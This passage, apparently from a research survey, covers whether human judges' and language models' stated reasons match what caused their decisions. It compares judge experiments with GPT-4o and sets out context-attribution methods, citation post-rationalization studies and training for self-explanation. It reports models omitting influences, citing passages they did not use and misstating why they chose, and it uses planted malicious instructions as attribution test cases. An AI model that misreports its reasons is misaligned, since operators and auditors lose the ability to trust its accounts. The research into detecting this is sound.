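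The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

Ignoring the precedent wasn't necessarily a legal error, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding. Being influenced by sympathy is harder to justify. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent, but none of the judges gave that reason.

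In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared the judges with 91 law students who had decided the same appeal. Posner and Saran gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows the rate at which each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression estimates that Posner and Saran report.

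| Defendant | Precedent supports | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The students and GPT-4o upheld more convictions when the precedent supported conviction, whoever the defendant was. Oddly, the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent was on his side. This may well be chance, because only 31 judges were spread over four versions.

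Across both precedents, the judges reversed the conviction 44% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 7% for the unsympathetic one. The lower-bound formula for label-dependent verdicts works here too, since Spamann and Klöhn assigned the defendants at random. Of the reversals for the sympathetic defendant, the share that needed him to be the sympathetic one is at least

(44 − 7) / 44 = 84%.

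The sample of judges is too small to support a precise figure. But if the figure is even roughly right, most of the judges who let the sympathetic defendant off gave legal reasons for a decision that also depended on his character.

### More judges and another case

In *Judges in the lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. They varied whether the precedent disfavored, favored or strongly favored the defendant, and again varied how sympathetic he was. The judges also had to set a prison sentence, so the experimenters exposed them to a short, medium or long sentence as a possible anchor.

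The precedent's effect was barely detectable. Spamann and colleagues estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and the anchor, neither of which should matter legally. The judges' written reasons differed from country to country, but neither the reasons nor the decisions differed between common-law countries, where precedents are formally a source of law, and civil-law countries, which rely more on codes.

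The sympathy effect doesn't appear in every kind of case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had 61 federal judges decide which US state's law should govern the damages from a car accident, a drier question than whether to uphold a war crimes conviction. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Across these studies, the small effect of the law is more consistent than the effect of sympathy, so they don't show that sympathy usually decides cases.

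### Equal mentions, unequal effects

Posner and Saran counted how many explanations mentioned the precedent. Their rule was lenient, since the word "precedent" or the name of either earlier case was enough. They also counted mentions of the tribunal's statute and of policy, meaning the judgment's effect on future behavior.

| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
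| Mention the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Mention policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Average length in words | 93 | 163 | 145 |

Judges and students mentioned the precedent about equally often, even though it had a large effect on the students' decisions and no detectable effect on the judges'. Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that it mattered equally to both groups. No explanation from any group mentioned sympathy, which affected only the judges.

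GPT-4o and the judges differed partly because the judges wrote less and so had less room to mention anything. When Posner and Saran adjusted for length, the judges' rate came closer to GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's 99% is also a poor measure of how often the precedent determined its decision. It upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported conviction and in 76% when the precedent supported reversal. Of the convictions it upheld with a supporting precedent, only 22% to 24% would have been reversed with the opposite precedent. GPT-4o reversed in 24% of runs with a precedent for reversal and in 2% with the opposite one, so at least 92% of those reversals depended on the precedent. Its opinions mentioned precedent almost every time, whether it upheld or reversed. A mention was therefore good evidence of influence when GPT-4o followed a precedent for reversal, but poor evidence when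 it upheld a conviction that it would usually have upheld anyway.

When Posner and Saran changed the instructions to tell GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, the defendant's character still made no significant difference, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. GPT-4o still mentioned precedent in 89% of its explanations. Chua and Evans found that models sometimes made the same kind of error, crediting planted cues that had made no difference.

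In another variation, GPT-4o took the role of a legal scholar and judged whether the trial court had been correct. This time the defendant's character did affect its answers, though it never said so in its explanations. Posner and Saran liken this to the human judges, who also left this influence out of their explanations. But the judges were more lenient toward sympathetic defendants, while GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

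### When a model mentions its precedents

GPT-4o's opinions do show that models can mention precedents. As an appeals judge, GPT-4o mentioned precedent almost every time, although in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment it never mentioned the invented dates that influenced its choice between two texts.

The two tasks called for different kinds of explanation. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge, gave it a summary of an earlier decision as precedent and asked for a paragraph explaining its rationale. Lawyers expect such a paragraph to discuss earlier decisions, but people don't generally expect a comparison of two short stories to depend on when they were written. The refund prompts allowed only one sentence for the reason, which left little room for past cases.

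An operator could probably get the model to mention precedents in more of its rationales by asking for something like a judicial opinion. But judging by GPT-4o's record, the model would also mention precedents that had no effect on the verdict.

It isn't clear how far this extends to newer models. Posner and Saran reran the appeal with several others, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The precedent had the expected effect in 13 of 14 reruns. The exception was GPT-4.1, which at one setting tended to decide against the precedent. Some of the models could read the case documents in full, and in half of those reruns sympathy affected the decisions, though in one it counted against the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries they had to give GPT-4o may have removed subtler details about the defendant's character. They report mention rates for GPT-4o but not for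 the newer models, so it's unknown whether those models mentioned either influence.

### Inferring one's own reasons

The judges may have known that sympathy influenced them and left it out because the law gives it no weight, or they may not have known. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued more generally for the second possibility. They held that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so when asked for a reason, they infer one from common beliefs about what usually leads to such choices. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings without knowing that they were identical. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

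Smith and Miller replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) that tests like this can be too demanding. Experimenters usually find an influence by comparing groups under different conditions, but each participant experiences only one condition. Participants' failure to report a difference between groups therefore doesn't show that they have no access to their own thinking.

The reply applies to the judges, each of whom read about only one defendant, and to a language model, since a single run contains only one set of labels. A single case doesn't show whether the decision would have been different with the other defendant or different labels. But the reply is only a partial excuse, because a judge can notice feeling sorry for one defendant without seeing the other, and a model can report that three similar requests carried DENY labels without seeing any APPROVE labels.

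There is weak evidence that the judges inferred their reasons from a general theory of how judges decide. Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would have more effect than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons fit that prediction better than their decisions do, as we would expect if the judges shared the professors' theory and used it to explain themselves. But a judge who knew that sympathy had mattered would also have had good reason to write the same opinion, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

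Three judges reversed the conviction but wrote reasons suggesting that they had meant to uphold it. Spamann and Klöhn treated these verdicts as slips and corrected their data to match the reasons. That is sensible for judges working under time pressure, but it assumes that the reasons reflected the judges' decisions better than the verdicts did, and someone testing faithfulness can't assume that. Posner and Saran found no such contradictions in GPT-4o's opinions, but that consistency is not evidence of faithfulness.

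### From judges to models

People and models can omit an influence from their explanations for the same outward reason: the expected form, such as a legal opinion that cites law or a policy verdict that cites policy, has no place for it. The experiments with judges also show that mention rates can be nearly identical in two groups whose decisions had different causes. This problem is not specific to people, since the instruction to consider sympathy also produced it in GPT-4o.

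Judges' motives for hiding influences are harder to attribute to a language model. A judge who admits to sympathy risks criticism and a successful appeal, but GPT-4o faced neither risk. Posner and Saran suggest that it followed precedent so strictly because its training text mostly repeats the official account, in which judges simply apply rules. A model could also learn from this text to leave other influences out of its explanations, since the judges who wrote it left them out. But nobody has tested this, and Chua and Evans suspect that training with reward models discourages models from mentioning influences, which would lead to the same behavior.

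The animal and shape experiments also apply only partly to language models. They show that resemblance to an earlier example can interfere with a rule that someone knows and could apply perfectly, so a written policy in the prompt doesn't necessarily decide the case. But an experimenter can remove or relabel the precedents in a prompt, which nobody could do with the examples that people held in memory.

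The 31 judges have different experience, so their results provide some evidence, however imprecise, about judges in general. GPT-4o's 100 decisions all came from one model and vary only because its output is partly random. When Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same random settings, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. More runs would give a better estimate of how GPT-4o decides this appeal, but they would provide no evidence about other models or other cases.

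Models have one advantage over judges as subjects. An experimenter can't have a judge decide the same appeal twice with different defendants, because the judge will remember the first version. With a model, the experimenter can run each version in a fresh session and repeat it as often as the budget allows. The experimenter can then measure how much a precedent matters in a particular case, whereas the experiments with judges could only compare averages across people.

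## Finding which retrieved text caused an answer

CaseLaw's operator can recount the votes to find out which past cases decided a verdict. A language model has no such votes, but its operator can change the prompt and run the model again. Most methods of context attribution, which score how much each piece of a prompt contributed to an output, rely on such reruns.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this search for causes contributive attribution. It differs from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, whether or not they caused it.

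### Three precedents, any two of which are enough

Suppose a model's prompt contains a refund request and three precedents, all labeled APPROVE. The model approves the request if the prompt contains at least two of the precedents and denies it otherwise. Together the precedents caused the approval, because the model would have denied the request without them. But three standard methods give different estimates of how much each precedent contributed.

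Leave-one-out attribution removes one source, keeps the rest and measures the change. Without the first precedent, the prompt still contains the other two and the model still approves, so the first precedent scores 0. So do the second and the third. When a model reports probabilities, the score is usually the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula as

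log *p*(*Y* | *C*, *X*) − log *p*(*Y* | *C* without *c*, *X*),

where *Y* is the answer, *C* the retrieved context, *c* the removed piece and *X* the rest of the prompt.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Calculating them here means adding the precedents to the prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each with the average change in the verdict when it is added. In this example, the verdict always changes when the second precedent is added. Each precedent is second in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3. The scores add up to 1, which represents the whole change from denial to approval.

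The last method includes or excludes each precedent by a coin toss and compares the approval rates with and without the first one. With the first precedent, the model approves 3/4 of the time, because it needs at least one of the other two to be present. Without it, the model approves 1/4 of the time, because it needs both others. The difference is 1/2.

All three methods average the effect of adding a precedent, but they weight the possible prompts differently. The table shows how much weight each gives to prompts that contain none, one or both of the other precedents.

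| Method | Neither of the others | One of the others | Both of the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Random subsets | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Adding a precedent changes the verdict only when the prompt already contains exactly one other, so each score equals the weight in that column.

The right method depends on what someone wants to know. A customer who asks whether one old file made the difference needs leave-one-out, which shows that it did not. An operator who wants to divide responsibility for the approval among the three files can use Shapley values. The random-subset average measures how much a file matters across many possible prompts, most of which the model never received.

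A leave-one-out score of zero therefore doesn't show that a precedent had no influence. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes a method for separating the prompt's influence from that of the model's existing knowledge. The method attributes influence to a piece of the prompt only if that piece accounts for at least an average share of the positive leave-one-out scores. If no score is positive, it attributes the whole answer to the model's existing knowledge. It would do so in the example, even though the answer depended on having two of the precedents.

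Retrieval makes this redundancy common, because a search program picks cases that resemble the target and so resemble each other. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) likewise calls it unrealistic to treat documents as independent when they all answer one query. The simplest remedy is to remove precedents in pairs as well as one at a time.

### Fitting a line to random removals

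Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for prompts with too many sources to try every combination. It works in four steps.

1. Choose random subsets of the sources, with each source in or out by a coin toss.
2. For each subset, remove the excluded sources from the prompt and compute the probability *p* that the model would give its original response.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because a straight line can run below 0 or above 1 and a probability can't.
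4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present, and use its weights as the scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, because usually only a few sources matter for any one statement. In one case, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Take the three precedents again, and for simplicity count an approval as 1 and a denial as 0 instead of using log-odds. The best-fitting line over the eight possible subsets is

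−1/4 + 1/2 × (number of precedents present).

Each precedent's weight is 1/2, the same as its random-subset average. For zero, one, two and three precedents, the line predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, but the true values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so every prediction is off by 0.25. The line also predicts that removing one precedent from the full prompt would lower approval by 0.5, when it would make no difference.

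A standard quality check might not catch this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test how well the scores rank the effects of random removals, using a rank correlation with a maximum of 1. In the example the correlation is 0.92, because the line predicts the order of the effects almost correctly, even though it mispredicts the effect of removing any one piece of text from the full prompt.

A linear model fits many real prompts better. In the 98-sentence case, removing both important sentences had an effect about equal to the sum of their separate effects. Across three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out and several methods that need less computation. When the context contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. However, precedents tend to reinforce each other, unlike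 a malicious instruction, which usually affects the answer on its own.

ContextCite can also score part of a response, such as the word APPROVE, while keeping everything the model wrote before it fixed. If the precedents influence the decision through the model's written reasoning, removing them may then barely change the probability of APPROVE, so they seem not to matter. To measure their whole effect, the operator has to let the model write its reasoning again after each removal.

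### Methods for few-shot examples

Researchers had already fitted linear models of this kind to few-shot examples. Nguyen and Wong's *In-context example selection with influences* (2023) scores an example by the average accuracy of prompts with it minus the average accuracy of prompts without it. For the single refund verdict, with approvals in place of accuracy, this is the same subtraction of 1/4 from 3/4. But Nguyen and Wong wanted to choose good examples for a prompt, so they average over many test questions. A precedent can have a high average score and still have had no effect on the verdict a particular customer is disputing.

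DETAIL, a method from 2024, avoids most of the reruns. It assumes that the model in effect fits a regression to the few-shot examples as it processes them, and builds that regression from the model's internal representations. It then applies an influence function, a formula that estimates how the fitted answer would change if one example counted for slightly less. This is fast, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the scores' accuracy depends on how closely the model behaves like the regression. DETAIL is closer to leave-one-out than to Shapley values because it starts from the full prompt and adjusts one example.

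### Rules about which sources are present

A single score per precedent can't show that any two precedents are enough to produce an answer. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) look for if-then rules instead. A retention rule specifies a set of sources that always leads to a certain output when all are present, whatever other sources are included. An omission rule specifies a set of sources whose combined absence always leads to a certain output.

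The refund example has three minimal retention rules, one for each pair of precedents. If precedents 1 and 2 are present, the model approves, and the same holds for 1 and 3 and for 2 and 3. The example also has three matching omission rules, such as "if precedents 1 and 2 are missing, the model denies." Together, these rules show that no single precedent was necessary or sufficient for approval.

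Rorseth and colleagues find retention rules by starting with the full set of sources and working down to smaller sets. A rule about a set holds only if every larger set containing it also gives the output, so once a set fails, the program can skip all the smaller sets inside it. In the example, it would take seven runs to test the full set, the three pairs and the three single precedents, and it would skip the empty prompt.

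The number of combinations doubles with each added source. With ten sources there are 1,024, and the search took about 250 runs for omission rules and 500 for retention rules on a set of factual questions. Rorseth and colleagues consider a full search impractical beyond ten sources. They suggest grouping the sources, discarding the groups that appear in no rule, and splitting the rest. In their example with 50 documents written to attack a model, this method found the responsible pair in at most 78 runs.

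These rules allow no exceptions, so random variation in the model's output can easily invalidate them. A rule about one source out of ten has to hold for all 512 subsets that contain it. If the model gives the expected output 99% of the time on each subset, the chance that all 512 outputs are as expected is about 0.6%. Rorseth and colleagues also found that their model sometimes guessed the right answer without the documents it supposedly needed. Similarly, if the model would approve a refund on the policy alone, the minimal retention rule would contain no precedents, which is correct and useful to know.

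### Removing a precedent, hiding its label or reversing it

Removing a precedent takes away both its facts and its outcome, so if the verdict changes, the operator can't tell which of them mattered. Hiding only the outcome label leaves the facts in place and tests whether the model needed the outcome. Reversing the label tests whether the verdict depended on the outcome being APPROVE rather than DENY.

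Reversing a label can change a verdict when removing the whole case doesn't. Suppose the model in the example approves only when APPROVE labels outnumber DENY labels by at least two. If the operator removes the first precedent or hides its label, two APPROVE labels remain and the model still approves. If the operator reverses the label, there are two APPROVE labels and one DENY label, so the model denies. A different model that approves whenever there are at least two APPROVE labels would still approve after the reversal. The two models give the same verdicts in every removal test, so only the reversal can distinguish them.

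Different tests can give very different results. In the hot-water refund, hiding the APPROVE labels on the weak precedents changed none of V4.1 Flash's approvals, removing the precedents halved the approvals, and reversing the labels eliminated them. An operator who ran only one of these tests could have reported no effect, a moderate effect or a total effect.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a test on factual questions that resembles reversing every label at once. They took a number from a model's answer, usually a year, replaced it with a false one in all the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original number was presumably answering from memory, while one that gave the false number was using the passages. In six open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify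 came from memory.

They then tested whether attribution methods could pick out the remembered claims. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a remembered claim above one taken from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite, run on one model, scored 0.51. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage takes away some support for an answer without supporting any rival answer. If several passages give the same year, the model can still find it in the others, as in the refund example. Replacing the year in every passage makes the model choose between the new year and the one it remembers.

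The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the retrieved passages, and averaged 0.79. But they mostly detect whether the model could produce the number from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the values, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. So being able to produce an answer from memory is weak evidence that the model's answer came from memory. Similarly, a model that would approve a refund based on the policy alone may still follow precedents that point to denial.

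The replacement test partly measures how implausible the replacement looks, a weakness that applies to reversed labels too. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year 4.6% of the time when the false year was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. In 140 cases, a quarter of the records for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the model's answer gave both the false value and the true one and objected to the source.

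A capable model might also treat a DENY label on a guest who had no running water as a likely error and disregard it. The verdict then wouldn't change, even though the model might still use a correct label. Comparing correct labels with hidden ones avoids this problem because neither version contains an obvious error.

### The number of runs

An operator with only a few precedents can calculate every score exactly by running all the possible prompts. Three precedents make eight prompts, and five make 32. With 16 cases, the number that CaseLaw retrieves, there are 65,536, so calculating exact Shapley values is impractical and operators have to estimate them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), for instance, trains a model to predict the value of a set of passages and then estimates Shapley values by random sampling.

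Leave-one-out needs only one run per source, but that is still a lot if the sources are the individual words of a long prompt. AttriBoT, a method from 2025, saves computation by reusing intermediate results, testing groups of sources first and substituting a smaller model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the number of runs instead. They estimate every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to *ε* using on the order of

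√(log(1/*ε*)) / *ε*

runs, however long the prompt is. Each of these runs is somewhat more expensive than an ordinary one.

Liaw and colleagues turn each word down by an amount between 0 and 1 instead of deleting it, and write the model's output as a Taylor series in those amounts. Backpropagation, the calculation developers use to train neural networks, gives the first-order effect of every word at once. Random combinations of words let them estimate the higher-order terms. The guarantee holds only if those terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. They found evidence consistent with stability in a model with a billion parameters. Their method makes it practical to ask which word of a precedent mattered, but it estimates leave-one-out values, so it can't solve the problem of redundant precedents.

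It also requires access to the model's internal calculations. Even the simpler formulas use the probability of the answer, and Abbas and colleagues point out that closed frontier models don't reveal the probabilities their method needs. An operator who sees only verdicts has to estimate them by repeating each prompt many times. Suppose the refund model approves 95% of the time, whether it is given all three precedents or any two of them. After one approval, the operator reruns the prompt three times, leaving out a different precedent each time. The chance that at least one rerun returns a denial is 14%, and that denial would make a precedent with no effect look decisive.

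Running each of the eight prompts 20 times would mean 160 runs in total, which is practical for a disputed claim but not for every refund. Fixing the model's random settings doesn't reliably remove the variation between runs, as Posner and Saran found when they repeated GPT-4o's appeal decisions.

### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights might offer an alternative that takes less computation, because they come from a single run. They set how strongly each position in a text draws on every other position as the model processes it. An operator could add up the weights on each precedent and treat the total as its influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this, and it came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The method might therefore work for a particular model, but the operator would have to confirm that with removal tests.

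An attention weight shows that information moved from one position to another, but not what later layers did with it. A model could attend strongly to a DENY label because it will copy the label, or because it is comparing the label with the policy and will reject it. Information can also travel indirectly, so a label may affect the verdict even when the final position pays it little attention. In the refund example, equal weights on the three precedents would be compatible with the verdict needing all three, any two or none. To establish a cause, researchers have to intervene, for example by disabling attention heads, as Jiao and colleagues did with conflicting examples.

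### Asking the model to cite its precedents

Requiring the model to cite the cases it relied on would take almost no extra work. Many systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), already require citations.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider such a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, states this, and then cites a retrieved document because it contains the same fact. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the document did not affect the statement. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, the term used earlier for Class-RAG's training explanations.

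Their definition is stricter than a purely causal one. If a model approves a refund because it misread a precedent, citing that precedent reports the cause accurately but fails the support condition, even though an auditor looking for bad decisions would want to see that citation.

Checking whether the cited text supports a claim can't show that the text caused the claim. *Cited but Unused* provides some evidence that models cite documents they didn't use. The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims they took from the passages. Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing passages that agree with what they have already written. But in their test the cited passages no longer contained the year that the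 model gave, so a competent checker should have noticed the mismatch, and the result shows a weakness of the checkers they used. Their explanation fits ordinary use better, where the passage does agree with the claim.

### Moving a citation with four words

To test citations, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a large model Cohere trained for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from an answer into another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had identified as relevant but hadn't cited.

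Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

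They found such a switch for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third such set, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. The control rate was zero in all four sets because removing the planted words restores the original prompt.

The control matters more for documents that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these documents because the model had cited them, so without the planting it cited all of them. After the planting, it cited 79% to 90% of them, counting a citation anywhere in the answer. Without the control, this could be mistaken for an alarming rate of post-rationalization.

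They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, which is unsurprising because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets its full reward. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so a large improvement is unlikely, but a small one is possible. All the models received fixed passages, however, and the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.

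One in seven is not an estimate of how many citations are post-rationalized. The altered passage contains some of the answer's words after the planting, so citing it may be a clumsy way of following the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and didn't check how often it happened. The test can also miss post-rationalization. If a model answers from memory and then carefully picks the best supporting passage, four planted words won't change its citation, even though it didn't use the passage it cites.

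### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it add a citation. They gave it the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activity from one run into the other. After each change, they measured how strongly the model favored opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

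One important signal was a name that appeared in both the document and the question. If both mention Uganda, for example, early layers mark the second mention as a match, and later layers use that mark to help determine whether the model cites. Many components contribute, but disrupting a single attention head in the middle layers could remove more than 60% of the effect. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it.

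Van Dort and Heuss also tried a 20% increase in the output of the components that favor citing, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. So whether this model cites a document can change while its answer stays the same. But the study covers one fairly small model and mostly uses prompts with one document. It also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so the processes behind citing and answering may overlap more than the results suggest.

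Precedents would make this kind of matching easy, because every retrieved case resembles the request. A model told to list the precedents it relied on might list the ones most similar to the request, including some that did not affect its answer.

### Testing a citation by removal

Operators can still use citations if they test them. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately measures how well the cited titles match the documents that the question requires and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations. SelfCite, a 2025 method, scores a citation by whether removing the cited text makes the statement less likely (necessity) and whether the statement stays likely when only the cited text remains (sufficiency).

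Suppose the refund model approves and cites precedents 1 and 2. If both are removed, one precedent remains and the model denies, so the citation passes the necessity test. If only those two are kept, the model still approves, so the citation also passes the sufficiency test. But a citation of 1 and 3, or of 2 and 3, would pass both tests too. No removal test can show that the model relied on the first two and not the third, because the three are interchangeable in every prompt. The accurate report would be that any two of the three precedents were enough.

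The operator can test a cited rule in the same way. If the rationale cites criterion 3, the operator first removes only that criterion, then restores it and removes all the precedents. If the model still approves without the criterion but not without the precedents, the rationale is a misreport. If it approves in both tests, the precedents weren't necessary, and citing the rule alone isn't a misreport. If it approves in neither, it needed both, and the rationale omits the precedents.

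## Training models to report what would change their answers

Removal and reversal tests need new runs for every disputed verdict, and only someone with access to the model can do them. Asking the model what would have changed its answer would take less work, if its replies were reliable. An operator can check a reply by making the change and comparing the result with what the model said. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the general method, counterfactual simulation, in which someone who has seen the input, the answer and the explanation predicts what the model will do with an altered input. A good explanation makes that prediction more accurate.

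### Experiments on ordinary behavior

Most studies of self-explanation plant a cue so that researchers know what to remove. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the causes of models' behavior in ordinary conversations. Their program, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behavior. It then makes various edits to the prompt, and CHIVE measures how often the behavior occurs after each one.

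In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code with two inputs named "max" and "min." In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the code could produce. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error occurred in one of 30 responses, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

Qwen3-8B also misreported the reason for a choice when no cue had been planted. It had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, but in its reasoning it cited the show's fame. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The shoppers who favored the stockings on the far right also overlooked the effect of position when they explained their choice.

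CHIVE turns these experiments into yes-or-no claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims in between. The false claims come from edits that the investigator thought worth trying, so they aren't easy to dismiss. The investigator also writes an explanation of the behavior, but the correct answers depend only on the measured changes.

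### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues first had an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, read Gemma's conversations and estimate the probability that each of 1,294 claims was true. Its AUROC was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity didn't improve this score. Because an outside model can predict this much from the conversation alone, researchers should compare a model's reports about itself with that baseline.

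They then trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 about its own. Each example consisted of one of the model's own conversations, a claim and the correct answer. On new claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

A harder test used planted cues, which the training data hadn't targeted. In one set, users gave their opinion on who had behaved badly in a Reddit dispute. In the other, exam questions came with cues such as a professor's opinion. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the cue. The answer changed in half the cases, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported rates of correct and incorrect "yes" answers.

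| Model whose answers are at issue | Predictor | Accuracy, user's opinion | Accuracy, exam cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, trained | 86.5% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 50% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, trained | 55.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 64.5% | 79.5% |

Training helped both models, but only Qwen3-8B beat Opus, and only on one set. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered "yes" and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered "no". Even after training, Qwen3.5-397B recognized only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had mattered.

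How often the model acknowledged the user's opinion also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked why it had given its answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B credited the opinion in 1% of the cases where it had mattered. When asked whether its answer would change without the opinion, it said yes in all of them. Both rates were the same in cases where the opinion hadn't mattered, so neither answer showed whether it had.

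Training on the investigators' written explanations worked less well. It raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at crediting cues from 59% to 68% but didn't improve Qwen3-8B's. When other models used the trained models' explanations to predict behavior, weak models did better but strong ones did worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Opus chose the behaviors and edits in Qwen3-8B's training data, so Karvonen and colleagues caution that Qwen3-8B's gains may be distilled from a stronger model. They therefore had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself, and it improved too. This suggests that a stronger investigator isn't essential, but it doesn't show how much of Qwen3-8B's gain came from Opus.

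### Rewarding reasoning that mentions the cue

Developers can also train the reasoning itself. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a chain of thought when another model could use it to predict the answer to an altered question. When the original question contained a planted cue, the altered question was the same but without the cue. The reward therefore favors reasoning that credits the cue when it changed the answer and not otherwise, but it doesn't discourage the model from following the cue.

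This raised the predictor's score by 35 points for planted cues but by only 2 points for more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The gains also did not carry over to cues that point away from an answer instead of toward one. A model that has learned to mention a professor's opinion may therefore still leave out three old refund decisions, unless its training included precedents.

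### Reports that follow the model's own changes

Training a model to explain its behavior can change that behavior, which leaves the training answers out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trained model reports its current behavior or repeats what it learned about its earlier behavior.

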